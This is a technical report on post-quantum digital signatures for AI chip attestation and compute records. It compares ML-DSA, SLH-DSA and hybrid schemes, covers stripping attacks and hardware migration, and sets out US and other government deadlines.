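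A dishonest signer could also prepare two messages in advance that share a signature, much as hash collisions are pairs of messages that share a hash. For SLH-DSA-256s, finding such a pair would take about 2^186 attempts, which is fewer than its security category would suggest but still far too many to be practical. ML-DSA defends against this by signing a hash of the message combined with the public key and using a long enough challenge hash.

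### Standards still in preparation

NIST chose a third signature scheme, FALCON, along with the designs behind ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and plans to publish it as FIPS 206 under the name FN-DSA. Like ML-DSA, it uses lattices, but the signer hashes the message to a point in space and uses the private key to find a lattice point close to it. According to *FN-DSA*, an entry in the company Project Eleven's registry of algorithms, the category 5 version has a 1,280-byte signature and a 1,793-byte public key. A million signatures would need 1.3 GB, less than a third of the space for ML-DSA-87.

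FALCON signatures are difficult to generate safely. The signer has to choose among nearby lattice points with carefully controlled probabilities, or its signatures will gradually reveal the private key. FALCON uses floating-point arithmetic for this, and rounding errors can distort the probabilities. NIST forbids floating-point arithmetic in ML-DSA and SLH-DSA.

Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update*, presented at NIST's conference in September 2025, described the draft FN-DSA standard as "basically written" and awaiting approval. NIST had not published it by mid-August 2026, according to wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization*. ML-DSA took about a year to go from public draft to final standard, so anyone who designs a chip around FN-DSA now risks the standard being finalized later than expected or with different details.

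NIST originally required every scheme to remain secure for 2^64 signatures per key, far more than most signers will ever make. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026), a NIST draft numbered SP 800-230, proposes six new versions of SLH-DSA with a limit of 2^24, about 16.8 million. The lower limit allows smaller signatures and faster verification. The new versions are meant for signing software, firmware and certificates, and NIST does not intend to approve them for general use. Comments on the draft closed in June 2026.

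The limit would not be a problem for an archive. A key that signed once a minute would take 32 years to reach it, though one that signed every second would take only 194 days. Exceeding the limit would weaken the key, so the signer has to keep a rough count of signatures. XMSS requires much more care, because reusing a one-time key even once can make forgery possible. Signing with the new versions can be slow, but Fluhrer (2026) points out in *An implementation optimization for SP800-230 and different parameter sets* that a signer can save a lot of time by storing some of the upper tree hashes with the private key.

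NIST is running a competition for additional signature schemes, largely because it wants alternatives that, unlike ML-DSA, do not depend on lattices. It reported on the second round in May 2026, in IR 8610. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a list of publications last updated in August 2026, contains no draft standard for any of the candidates. They may matter for hardware in the 2030s, but a record signed in 2027 will have to use an older scheme.

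### Device reports and archive seals

ML-DSA is the better choice for the reports that chips sign themselves. It signs quickly, doesn't need a counter that the operator could reset, and adds less than 5 kB to a report. Regenscheid describes post-quantum algorithms as comparable in speed to those in common use. For records that might be disputed after a decade, ML-DSA-87 seems worth the extra 1.3 kB per signature over ML-DSA-65, since its wider safety margin could keep signatures secure if lattice attacks improve moderately.

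SLH-DSA suits the seals that an archive adds to its records. One seal can cover any number of records, because the archive can combine their hashes in a tree and sign only the root. An archive that made one seal a day with SLH-DSA-256s would produce 109 MB of signatures in ten years, and a signing time of a second or more would hardly matter. SLH-DSA also suits a manufacturer's root key, which signs few certificates but has to remain trustworthy for as long as anyone might need to check a chip's reports.

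Using ML-DSA and SLH-DSA together reduces the reliance on lattice-based cryptography. If an archive seals a report signed with ML-DSA on the day it arrives, using SLH-DSA for the seal, ML-DSA has to resist forgery only until that day, provided later readers trust the seal's date.

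## Signing with an old and a new algorithm together

When a device signs a record, it can also reduce its reliance on ML-DSA by using a hybrid signature, which consists of a classical signature and a post-quantum signature on the same message. If the March 2027 record had both an ECDSA P-384 signature and an ML-DSA-87 signature, a forger who could break only one of the algorithms could not produce a false record that passed both checks.

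*Hybrid Signature Spectrums* (Bindel, Hale and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hybrid unforgeability" to mean that nobody can forge the pair of signatures while at least one of the two algorithms remains secure. The document, which the IETF published as RFC 9955, explains what hybrid signatures can and cannot guarantee but does not recommend a particular design.

### Why the verifier must require both

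The protection from using two signatures depends on whether the verifier requires both or accepts either one. Suppose, for illustration, that by 2038 there is a 40% chance that someone can forge P-384 signatures and a 3% chance that someone can forge ML-DSA-87 signatures, and that the two are independent. If the verifier requires both signatures, a forger must be able to forge both, and the chance of that is 1.2%. If the verifier accepts either one, forging one is enough, and the chance rises to 41.8%, which is far worse than using ML-DSA-87 alone and slightly worse than using P-384 alone.

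People may end up with the second rule, which few would choose deliberately, because they need old software to keep working. A tool written before ML-DSA existed can check only the ECDSA signature, so the signer has to let it ignore the ML-DSA one. Bindel and colleagues point out that this tool loses hybrid unforgeability, while a newer tool that checks both signatures on the same record still has it. An archive should therefore store both signatures, even if its software in 2027 can check only one.

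Whoever receives a record should also check both signatures when it arrives. A dishonest company might file a record with a valid P-384 signature and a deliberately faulty ML-DSA one. If the inspector's tool checked only the P-384 signature, the company could disown the record in 2038 by pointing out that it never had the two valid signatures the rules required.

### Separate, nested and composite signatures

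The simplest hybrid is two ordinary signatures side by side, each with its own key and certificate. The manufacturer can use existing, approved implementations of both algorithms unchanged. But nothing connects the two signatures, so if someone deletes one, the record looks like a normal one with a single signature.

In a nested hybrid, the device signs the record with ECDSA, then uses ML-DSA to sign the record and the ECDSA signature together. Replacing the ECDSA signature therefore invalidates the ML-DSA one. However, removing the outer ML-DSA signature leaves an ordinary ECDSA-signed record.

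A composite signature treats the two keys as one key and the two signatures as one signature, with a single algorithm identifier. *Composite ML-DSA for use in X.509 Public Key Infrastructure and CMS* (Ounsworth, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the scheme that the IETF later adopted. The device hashes the record, puts a fixed prefix and a label for the exact pair of algorithms in front of the hash, and signs the result with both keys. The verifier rebuilds the same string, checks both signatures and returns a single true or false. Software that does not recognise the identifier cannot fall back on checking only one of the two signatures.

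Bindel and colleagues also describe fused hybrids, which combine the internal steps of the two algorithms. EdDSA, a classical scheme, and ML-DSA both use a commitment, a challenge and a response, so a signer could hash both commitments together and use the resulting challenge for both responses. Neither half of the signature would then be valid alone. The method would not suit chips that sign with P-384, because they use ECDSA, which lacks this structure. A fused scheme also changes the component algorithms, so a manufacturer might need new approval for it.

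### The stripping attack

In a stripping attack, someone removes one of the two signatures and presents the rest as a complete record. As long as P-384 is secure, the attack does limited harm, because the remaining signature still covers the true statement. After the break date, a forger can take the March 2027 record, discard the ML-DSA signature, change the total from 8×10^24 to 2×10^25 operations and sign the new text with the recovered P-384 key. A verifier who still accepts classical signatures from that machine would accept the forgery.

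Adding the words "this record must have two signatures" to the text would not stop the forger, who could delete them before signing. Bindel and colleagues explain that such a label is circular, because the verifier needs the label to know which signatures to demand and needs the signatures to know that the label is intact.

Combining two signatures can give two levels of protection against someone removing one of them. Under weak non-separability, the removal leaves some evidence, but the remaining signature may still pass an ordinary check. Under strong non-separability, the remaining signature fails that check. The composite scheme labels the signed text with a prefix, which gives only the weak form for ECDSA, because an ordinary ECDSA verifier would accept the P-384 half if someone presented the prefixed string as the message.

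The composite scheme therefore also puts evidence that both signatures are required in the certificate, which contains both public keys as a single composite key. A verifier who finds that key in the certificate chain knows that an ECDSA signature alone is incomplete, regardless of the record's text.

A hybrid signature works only if the certificates above the device's key are hybrid too. If the manufacturer's root key were still a P-384 key, a forger could recover it and certify the device's P-384 key as an ordinary, non-hybrid key. In a chain like the H100's, all five certificates would need to change.

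Reusing a key would open another gap. An H100 already has a P-384 key in its fuses, with a certificate for classical use. If a manufacturer added ML-DSA to such a chip through a firmware update and kept the old key as the classical half, a record stripped of its ML-DSA signature would still verify under the old certificate. Ounsworth and colleagues' scheme forbids using a component key both alone and in a composite, but Bindel and colleagues stress that this rule is a policy, not a cryptographic guarantee, so it fails if some verifiers ignore it.

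The old certificate would still exist even if the machine got a new P-384 key. An archive would also need to reject any record that has only a classical signature and is dated after the machine's move to hybrid signatures. Records from before the change would remain exposed, as they would after any upgrade.

### The IETF standard

The IESG, the committee that approves IETF standards, accepted the composite scheme as a Proposed Standard on 22 April 2026. According to the IESG's *Protocol Action* (2026), many participants had asked for fewer combinations of algorithms, but each combination had supporters. The IETF's *Composite ML-DSA for use in X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* (2026) lists 18 pairs, including ML-DSA-87 with ECDSA P-384. Ishikiriyama (2026) reports in *Two Signatures, One Certificate* that the IETF had published the standard as RFC 10073 by late November.

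RFC 10073 covers certificates, but an archive of stored records also needs a format for the signed data. In May 2026 the IESG approved composite ML-DSA for one widely used format, the Cryptographic Message Syntax. NVIDIA's and Intel's verification services return tokens in a JSON format, and *PQ/T Hybrid Composite Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (Prabel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a similar draft specification for that format. Apple has committed to composite algorithms for signed and encrypted email in its programme for trusted root certificates, according to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026). A company designing an attestation format in December 2026 can therefore use RFC 10073 for the certificates instead of inventing its own standard.

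The extra storage is trivial. Adding a P-384 signature to an ML-DSA-87 one makes it only about 2% larger.

### A second signature on the same record

The composite scheme lacks strong unforgeability, which ML-DSA alone provides. The standard security goal is to prevent an attacker from forging a signature on a new message. Strong unforgeability also prevents an attacker from producing a second valid signature on a message that has already been signed. ECDSA doesn't have this property, so the composite doesn't either.

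Anyone can copy the March 2027 record, keep the ML-DSA half and replace s with n − s in the ECDSA half. Both halves still verify, so the record now has two valid composite signatures. Using EdDSA for the classical half would prevent this only until a quantum computer recovered the EdDSA key. An attacker could then make a new classical signature on the old record and attach it to the old ML-DSA signature.

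People argued about this weakness on NIST's public forum in October 2025, in replies to Moody's *SP 800-227 is published* (2025), an announcement about key establishment. John Mattsson of Ericsson accepted such hybrids for as long as NIST allowed ECDSA, which has the same weakness. He expected NIST to disallow RSA and elliptic curves in 2035, and wanted it to require any hybrid after that to keep ML-DSA's strong unforgeability.

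Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare replied with two constructions:

- The signer creates a fresh one-time key from hash chains. ML-DSA and the classical algorithm each sign the record together with the one-time public key, and the one-time key then signs both signatures. Changing either signature would require a new one-time signature, which the attacker can't make. This adds about 300 bytes and a fair amount of hashing.
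- The signer nests the signatures, with ML-DSA on the outside. Replacing s with n − s changes the text that ML-DSA signed, so the ML-DSA check fails. This costs almost nothing but gives strong unforgeability only while ML-DSA is secure.

Westerbaan thought the first too resource-intensive to be the default. He questioned the second by asking why anyone willing to rely entirely on ML-DSA for this property would add a classical signature. He feared that every hybrid would have three incompatible versions, and preferred to design protocols that need only the standard goal. Mattsson answered that many developers would not know the difference and would assume that a hybrid is always at least as secure as its parts. If ML-DSA remains secure, as he thought likely, those developers would have weakened their systems by adding a second algorithm.

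The same month, Prabel (2025) proposed a strongly unforgeable hybrid in *SUF Hybrid Signature*. Prabel's reason was that parallel hybrids lose non-repudiation, the assurance that signers cannot plausibly disown what they signed, once a quantum computer can break the classical half.

For a compute record, the weakness seems minor. The total remains 8×10^24 operations, and a company that disowned the P-384 half would still have to explain the ML-DSA half. But if a registry carelessly identified each filing by a hash of the whole file, including its signature, someone could submit the altered copy as a second filing. The registry might then count the run twice and get 1.6×10^25 operations, well over the limit. It could avoid this by identifying filings by a hash of the statement alone.

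### The 2027 record under four possible breaks

The table below gives the result when someone presents a forged version of the March 2027 record in 2038. The last column replaces P-384 with SLH-DSA-256s, the hash-based scheme.

| What the forger can break | P-384 and ML-DSA-87, both required | P-384 and ML-DSA-87, either accepted | ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA-256s, both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the curve nor the lattice scheme | Forgery fails | Forgery fails | Forgery fails |
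| The curve only | Forgery fails on ML-DSA | Forgery passes | Forgery fails on both |
| The lattice scheme only | Forgery fails on P-384 | Forgery passes | Forgery fails on SLH-DSA |
| Both the curve and the lattice scheme | Forgery passes | Forgery passes | Forgery fails on SLH-DSA |

The second row is the case to plan for, and in it the hybrid is exactly as strong as ML-DSA alone. P-384 helps only in the third row, where somebody has broken ML-DSA but not P-384. That attack would almost certainly have to run on an ordinary computer or exploit a faulty implementation, because a quantum computer large enough to break ML-DSA could probably break P-384 as well.

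The classical signature is therefore useful mainly before the break date. If someone published an ordinary attack on ML-DSA in 2031, records signed only with ML-DSA would be in doubt at once, but records with a hybrid signature would remain credible while P-384 held, giving their owners time to protect them another way.

Combining algorithms does not help if an attacker compromises the signing device. Both keys would probably be stored in the same chip, so someone who could extract one could extract the other. If the counting program reported a false total, the device would sign that total with both keys, and both signatures would be valid.

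### Two post-quantum signatures instead

Bindel and colleagues use "hybrid" for any combination of signature algorithms, including two post-quantum ones. For an archive, ML-DSA with SLH-DSA is more durable than an old algorithm with a new one, because both would still be secure after quantum computers break the old algorithms. A forger would then have to defeat both the lattice-based ML-DSA and the hash-based SLH-DSA.

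The two signatures total 34,419 bytes, about seven times as many as P-384 with ML-DSA-87, and SLH-DSA is probably too slow for reports that GPUs sign every minute. But the March 2027 record needs only one signature for a whole training run, made by a program in the data centre. An extra 30 kB and a second or so of computing are negligible there, so there is a strong case for adding SLH-DSA to such summary records.

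The IETF's July 2026 draft *Composite FN-DSA and LMS Digital Signature Algorithm* combines a lattice scheme, FN-DSA, with a hash-based one, LMS. Both produce much smaller signatures than SLH-DSA-256s. The drawback is that a company that controls the machine might reset the LMS counter. This would weaken LMS and leave the record relying on FN-DSA alone, which defeats the purpose of combining them.

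### The disagreement between governments

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, and its French counterpart, ANSSI, have advised using lattice schemes only in combination with classical ones. They consider hash-based signatures mature enough to use alone. According to an IETF draft on composite ML-DSA for web connections, some jurisdictions already recommend or require such combinations of lattice and classical schemes.

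The record of NIST's competition gives some basis for their caution. Bindel and colleagues cite an analysis by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who found that attacks published by 2023 had broken 48% of the first-round proposals and 36% of those that NIST advanced to the second round. These figures include many weak candidates, so they are poor evidence about ML-DSA, which survived. New code is probably the greater worry. Researchers found that some software for Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, leaked secrets through small variations in its running time. The first ML-DSA circuits in AI chips could also have mistakes, which nobody could repair after manufacture.

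The NSA prefers post-quantum signatures alone and does not require a classical signature alongside them in national security systems. For those systems it chose ML-DSA-87 for general use, and LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware. Its main objection to hybrids is complexity. Security products fail more often through errors in implementation or configuration than through broken algorithms, and a hybrid has more parts to get wrong. Organisations that adopt a hybrid will also have to migrate again later to remove the classical half. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also leans towards post-quantum signatures alone, so the disagreement is not simply between America and Europe.

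In the earlier illustrative example, ML-DSA alone has a 3% chance of failing. The hybrid has a 1.2% chance, plus the chance that a mistake in combining the algorithms lets a forgery through, so it is better if the chance of such a mistake is below 1.8%. After the break date, P-384 is certain to fail, so the hybrid can no longer be better than ML-DSA alone, and any such mistake makes it worse. Hybrids therefore make sense only for someone who both worries about lattices and expects quantum computers to arrive late.

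NIST allows hybrid signatures but doesn't require them. Moody and colleagues cover them in a separate section of the final version of IR 8547, NIST's transition report. Under NIST guidance quoted by Bindel and colleagues, a validated product may produce a hybrid signature if at least one component is a properly implemented, approved algorithm. NIST doesn't count unapproved components toward the signature's security. P-384 is still approved, but according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the final report deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030. From then on, American approval will depend on the ML-DSA component.

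A hybrid seems worth having for AI hardware designed in the next few years, because the ML-DSA implementations will be new, the P-384 circuits are already in the chips, and most forecasts leave several years in which P-384 could still help. An AI agreement with both American and European members would need a format that each could accept. Two separate signatures would let one government require both while another checked only ML-DSA, whereas a composite signature would oblige everyone to check both. The agreement would have to require every member to check the ML-DSA signature, because a government that accepted P-384 alone could still be fooled by a record with a forged P-384 signature and the ML-DSA signature removed.

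## Moving AI hardware to post-quantum signatures, and the deadlines

An agreement can demand ML-DSA signatures only from chips that can make them. NVIDIA built a P-384 key into the H100, and the owner can't replace that key the way a website replaces its certificate. Other parts of the system are ordinary software that a vendor could change much sooner. A data centre could therefore spend years using a post-quantum verification service to check reports from chips that still sign with an elliptic curve.

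### What an update can fix and what needs new silicon

| Part | Role | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret in the chip's fuses | Gives the chip its identity | New silicon, unless the chip can protect a second secret |
| Start-up code in read-only memory (ROM) | Checks the signature on the first firmware | New silicon |
| Later firmware | Measures the system and signs reports | Update, if the security processor has enough memory |
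| SPDM, the device-to-host protocol | Carries certificates and signed reports | Update on both sides |
| Separate TPM chip | Signs the server's start-up measurements | Usually a new chip |
| Certificates | Link the chip's key to the manufacturer | Reissue, once the chip has a post-quantum key |
| Vendor's verification service | Checks reports and signs tokens | Software update |

The secret in the fuses is the hardest part to upgrade. A firmware update might give an H100 the code for ML-DSA, but the new key has to come from a secret that nobody can work out from public data. An ML-DSA key pair comes from a 32-byte seed. If that seed were a hash of the fused P-384 private key, an attacker after the break date could compute the P-384 key from its public key, hash it the same way, and get the ML-DSA key too.

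A safer upgrade would take four steps:

1. The updated firmware generates an ML-DSA key pair from fresh randomness.
2. The GPU uses its old P-384 key to sign the new public key, together with a nonce from the manufacturer.
3. The manufacturer checks that signature and issues a certificate for the new key, signed with ML-DSA.
4. From then on, verifiers accept only the new certificate for that GPU.

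The manufacturer has to do this before the break date, while the P-384 signature in step 2 is still good evidence that the request came from a real GPU. The GPU also needs a way to keep the new private key when the power is off without exposing it to the operator. It could use spare fuses, or ordinary storage encrypted with some other secret in the chip. NVIDIA documents too little of the H100's design for outsiders to know whether it has either.

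The ROM can't change after manufacture. If it can check only classical signatures, an attacker who recovers the manufacturer's firmware-signing key can write firmware that the chip will accept.

The H100's attestation uses SPDM, a standard from the industry body DMTF. The host and the device agree on a version and a set of algorithms before they exchange the nonce, certificates and signed report. Both need new software to use ML-DSA, and a host that still accepts P-384 during the negotiation gains little from the upgrade.

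Post-quantum signatures can also make a certificate chain too large for older versions of SPDM, which limit it to 64 kB. The keys and signatures for five certificates take about 36 kB with ML-DSA-87, which fits, but 149 kB with SLH-DSA-256s.

The verification service is the easiest part to change, because NVIDIA could start signing its tokens with ML-DSA without modifying any GPUs. If the March 2027 record included such a token, a forger in 2038 could fake the GPU's signature but not the token. A reader would still have to trust that NVIDIA had checked the report properly and dated the token honestly.

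### Firmware checks and signed reports

A maker can truthfully say a chip has post-quantum protection if the chip checks firmware with a post-quantum signature, even when it signs every attestation report with ECDSA. For example, Infineon's SLB 9672, a TPM introduced in 2022, checks its firmware updates with XMSS but signs attestations with RSA or elliptic curves.

Checking firmware is easier for a chip than signing reports, which requires it to protect a secret key and sign quickly. To check firmware, the chip needs only the manufacturer's public key, or a hash of it, and an LMS or XMSS check is almost entirely hashing. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) recommends hash-based signatures for this purpose. The manufacturer, not the chip, has to keep count of used keys.

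For an archive, the signature on the reports matters more than the chip's firmware checks. If the reports are signed with ECDSA, a forger with a large enough quantum computer can backdate them without having the chip.

A narrower gap remains if a GPU signs its reports with a post-quantum algorithm but still checks its firmware with a classical signature. Suppose a company still has one of its 2027 GPUs in 2038, and the manufacturer's firmware-signing key has been recovered with a quantum computer. The company could use that key to sign its own firmware, load the firmware, and make the GPU put a genuine ML-DSA signature on a false report dated March 2027.

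DICE, a design from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), which also writes the TPM standard, would help here. Before running each piece of firmware, the chip hashes it and mixes the hash into the next key. Altered firmware therefore gets a different key, and its certificate lists the new hash. The false report's signature would not match the key that signed the GPU's real reports in 2027.

### What supports post-quantum attestation at the end of 2026

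The most complete public design is Caliptra, an open-source security block that chipmakers can build into processors, GPUs and other data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched the project in 2022. Microsoft announced version 2.1, with post-quantum cryptography, in October 2025 (Bryankel (2025), in *Caliptra 2.1*).

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification describes a random secret that the manufacturer stores in the fuses in encrypted form. When the chip powers on, the hardware decrypts the secret, derives identity keys from it for both P-384 and ML-DSA-87, and erases the decrypted copy. The derivation works in only one direction, so an attacker who recovers the P-384 key can't work back to the secret and compute the ML-DSA key. This avoids the problem with hashing the H100's fused key.

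Following the DICE design, the identity key then signs a certificate for a second key, which signs a certificate for a third, and so on up to the running firmware. According to the specification, each certificate has both a P-384 and an ML-DSA-87 signature. Caliptra can also check ML-DSA-87 signatures on the rest of the chip's firmware and sign messages, including reports, for the part of the chip that answers SPDM requests. Slides on version 2.0 from the CHIPS Alliance (2025) list a quantum-resistant version of this signing service.

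The design has some limits:

- The specification's tables of certificate fields still list only ECDSA, although its text requires both signatures. A designer who followed the tables would produce a classical certificate.
- In "passive" mode, the chipmaker's own start-up code checks most of the other firmware. If that code uses classical signatures, adding Caliptra does not fix it.
- The identity certificate expires at the end of 9999, and nobody can renew the identity behind it. The owner can add fresh randomness to the second key, but there is room for only two additions, and they change the key without changing the algorithm. If someone broke ML-DSA, owners of Caliptra chips would have much the same problem that H100 owners have now.
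- The threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package. A company under inspection has its chips in its own building and may have a strong motive to try.

A chipmaker can help to design Caliptra without putting version 2.1 into a particular product, so a buyer has to ask about each model.

SPDM, the device-to-host protocol, is ready in principle, since DMTF added ML-DSA and SLH-DSA in version 1.4, published in 2025. TPMs are at an earlier stage. Unlike version 1.2, the TPM 2.0 standard lets makers add new algorithms. The TCG has been working on post-quantum ones, but a new standard won't add ML-DSA to the TPMs already soldered into servers.

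The chips are further behind. NVIDIA's H100 and GB200 systems, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP all sign attestations with elliptic curves, according to the documentation described earlier, though newer models may differ. Google's company-wide migration target of 2029 presumably includes its TPU accelerators, but it doesn't show that they support post-quantum signatures yet. Buyers could find out whether any chip does by asking for a sample attestation report and checking that it has a valid ML-DSA signature and a chain of ML-DSA certificates above it.

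MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, found that signatures lagged in the wider market too, while products with post-quantum key exchange were already shipping, as Ivezic (2026) reports in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*. This is to be expected, because two computers can adopt a new key exchange as soon as both have the software, whereas a new signature also needs new keys, new certificates and a new root, and often new hardware to protect them.

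### Prototypes

Researchers have built post-quantum attestation for ordinary computers. In *Integration of Post-Quantum Cryptography in the Keylime Agent for Quantum-Safe Remote Attestation*, Vaccaro, Bravi and Lioy added ML-DSA-87 to Keylime, a widely used open-source system for checking cloud servers. Keylime's agent runs on the machine being checked and returns measurements signed by that machine's TPM.

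The prototype runs a software TPM with ML-DSA-87 inside TrustZone, a protected area of Arm processors, instead of using a separate TPM chip. Linux checks for a TPM only while its kernel is starting, and the software TPM starts later. Linux would therefore have missed the TPM and stopped recording its measurements there, so Vaccaro and colleagues had to change that part of Linux to detect the TPM afterwards.

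ML-DSA-87's private key is 4,896 bytes, versus 48 for P-384. A server can easily handle this, but it may be harder for a small security processor. The software TPM also gives weaker protection than a tamper-resistant chip, and the programs inside TrustZone are not isolated from one another. The prototype is good evidence that existing attestation software can switch to ML-DSA, but not that a GPU can.

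In the January 2026 paper mentioned above, D'Onghia and Lioy recommend hash-based signatures for checking firmware and SHA-384 or a longer hash for recording measurements. For attestation reports, they want a scheme that both signs and verifies quickly, since slow attestation gives an attacker more time before anyone notices. They cite an earlier comparison in which FALCON did better than ECDSA and an early version of ML-DSA. FALCON still has no final standard and is difficult to implement safely, so their other recommendation, that devices should be able to change the algorithm later, seems more useful for now.

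#### Fewer signatures with AMORT-V1

The most detailed attempt to reduce this overhead comes from industrial control. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier measurement on factory controllers, in which hash-based signing took 88% to 99% of the time for each attestation. Its protocol signs reports in batches instead of individually.

Each report has a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the report and a secret key. MACs are much faster than signatures, but anyone who can check a MAC can also make one, because both tasks use the same key. The protocol works as follows:

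1. The device and a central controller use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key. The controller signs a record that opens the session.
2. The device sends numbered reports, each with a MAC that the controller can check at once.
3. The controller combines the reports in a hash tree. At intervals it signs a checkpoint containing the root of the tree, the hash of the previous checkpoint, and the range of report numbers and a separate hash for each device.
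4. The device then releases another key, which lets outsiders check that the reports really came from it.

The last step is necessary because the controller knows the shared key and could have written the reports itself. Each report has a second MAC, made with a key that only the device knows. These keys form a chain in which hashing one key gives the one before it, and the controller's opening record contains the start of the chain. When the device releases a key, an auditor hashes it repeatedly until it reaches the start, which confirms that the key belongs to the chain, and then checks the second MAC. The signed checkpoint has fixed the report by then, so the controller can't change it without contradicting the checkpoint.

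Each device has a separate hash because an earlier version failed a test. In that version, the controller could replace one device's report with a different one while the totals and number ranges still looked right. With the separate hash, anyone who has that device's reports can detect the swap.

Das and colleagues tested the protocol on seven Raspberry Pi 5 computers, five of them running factory-control software. The controller's overhead was 90 times lower than with an ML-DSA signature on every report, and 878 times lower when the controller also had to save each report permanently before continuing. An auditor needed 2.95 microseconds per report to check which device had sent it. With 10,000 simulated devices, the controller needed 6.18 microseconds and 155 bytes per report.

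These numbers would suit a large AI cluster. If 10,000 GPUs each reported once a minute, a year's AMORT-V1 reports would take about 0.8 TB, compared with 24 TB for ML-DSA-87 signatures alone. An auditor could check the origin of all 5.3 billion reports in a little over four hours. But nobody has run AMORT-V1 on AI chips, and it assumes that attackers can't physically extract keys or tamper with the program that takes the measurements.

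Long-term archives would also be vulnerable to forgery by the company under inspection, which would probably run the controller. Once a device has released its keys, the company could write false reports, add correct MACs and sign a second set of checkpoints with old dates, all without a quantum computer. Only someone with a copy of the original checkpoints could see that the two sets conflict. Each checkpoint for 10,000 GPUs would probably be smaller than a megabyte, so sending copies to several governments every day would take little bandwidth.

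### The deadlines and whom they cover

#### United States

Executive Order 14412, signed on 22 June 2026, sets the firmest deadline for signatures. It requires federal agencies to use post-quantum signatures in their "high value assets" and "high impact systems" by 31 December 2031 (Federal Register, 2026). High impact systems are those rated "high" for the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. The order excludes national security systems, which have their own rules.

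Two days later the White House budget office issued instructions to agencies in memorandum M-26-15, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). The memorandum sets out inventories in 2026 and 2027, pilots until 2028, and the move to post-quantum key establishment by 2030 and signatures in 2031. The remaining systems have until 2035, depending on their risk and on what vendors sell by then.

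The memorandum requires device attestation, "often rooted in a Trusted Platform Module", to move to post-quantum algorithms so that attackers can't impersonate devices. Agencies must also set up their applications to issue and check tokens with post-quantum signatures, and should prioritize replacing or retiring equipment that cannot support the new algorithms. All of this would apply to a high-impact federal system that relied on H100 attestation.

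Ivezic (2026) points out in *OMB M-26-15* that Vought does not define when a system has made the transition, which leaves agencies room to interpret the deadline. Supporting ML-DSA might be enough, or an agency might have to switch off ECDSA. The difference matters for compute records because a verifier that still accepts a P-384 signature alone will accept a forgery. Ivezic also warns that validated products using the new algorithms may not be available in time, although the order tells NIST to speed up validation.

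The memorandum could also confuse anyone considering a protocol like AMORT-V1, because it advises against "symmetric-key-based protocols", and MACs use symmetric keys. Ivezic explains that the concern is how the two sides get the shared key, which may have been sent over a connection that a quantum computer could break. AMORT-V1 sets up its keys with ML-KEM, so it should not have this weakness.

NIST's final transition report, IR 8547 by Moody and colleagues, has a longer timetable. NIST will deprecate classical public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). People may still use a deprecated algorithm at their own risk. These rules apply to federal systems, though many companies follow NIST's standards voluntarily.

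Agencies may struggle to meet these dates. NIST wrote that the deadlines "leave little margin", according to Coker, and it estimates that adopting the new algorithms across existing technology could take 10 to 20 years. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office reported that none of the 24 agencies it examined had fully carried out three preparatory practices.

The NSA has separate rules for national security systems, called CNSA 2.0. New equipment must generally comply from January 2027, and the new algorithms become mandatory at the end of 2031. In December 2026 the NSA called for a faster move, which may bring these dates forward. The rules do not include SLH-DSA, which civilian agencies may use. A chipmaker that chose SLH-DSA for its root key, a sensible choice for long-lived records, might therefore need a second root key for military customers.

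#### Other governments and companies

A European Union roadmap published in June 2025 recommends that member states protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and as many others as feasible by the end of 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends completing an inventory and a plan by 2028, the most important upgrades by 2031 and the rest by 2035. Coker reports that Canada, Australia and Japan have also set milestones for critical government systems.

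China is choosing its own post-quantum algorithms. In February 2025 its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited proposals from around the world. Malaysia is developing its own too, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*. Different national standards could be a problem for an international AI agreement. If China does not accept ML-DSA and the United States does not accept China's algorithm, chips may need to sign with both. A chip whose algorithms are built into the silicon couldn't add the second one later.

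Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare plan to finish their own migrations by 2029, about two years before the executive order's deadline for signatures. Amazon's cloud business, Apple, IBM and Meta have begun adding the new algorithms to their products.

| Rule or target | Date for post-quantum signatures | Does it bind a private AI data centre? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14412 | End of 2031 | No, unless it hosts a high-value or high-impact federal system |
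| Memorandum M-26-15 | 2031 for priority systems, 2035 for others | Only through its work for federal agencies |
| NIST IR 8547 | Classical algorithms deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Only where a contract or regulation requires NIST's standards |
| NSA's CNSA 2.0 | New equipment from 2027, mandatory use at the end of 2031 | Only for national security systems |
| EU roadmap | End of 2030 for high-risk uses, 2035 for most others | No, it is a recommendation to governments |
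| British guidance | 2031 for priorities, 2035 for everything | No, it is advice |
| Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare | 2029 | No, these are voluntary targets |

### Whether any deadline reaches AI companies

None of these deadlines requires a private company to change the signatures on chips it uses only to train its own models. The executive order offers critical infrastructure operators help with their plans but sets no deadline for them.

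A binding rule would most likely come through federal purchasing. The order calls for a proposed regulation by 19 December 2026 that would make "covered contractors" comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. Most leading AI companies want government business, but the effect would depend on who counts as a covered contractor and whether the rule applies to all of a contractor's computers or only those that handle government work. A training cluster with no government data could easily fall outside the rule.

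Agencies must also divide the migration work with their approved cloud providers. A provider might run its government services on post-quantum hardware and leave the rest of its data centres unchanged.

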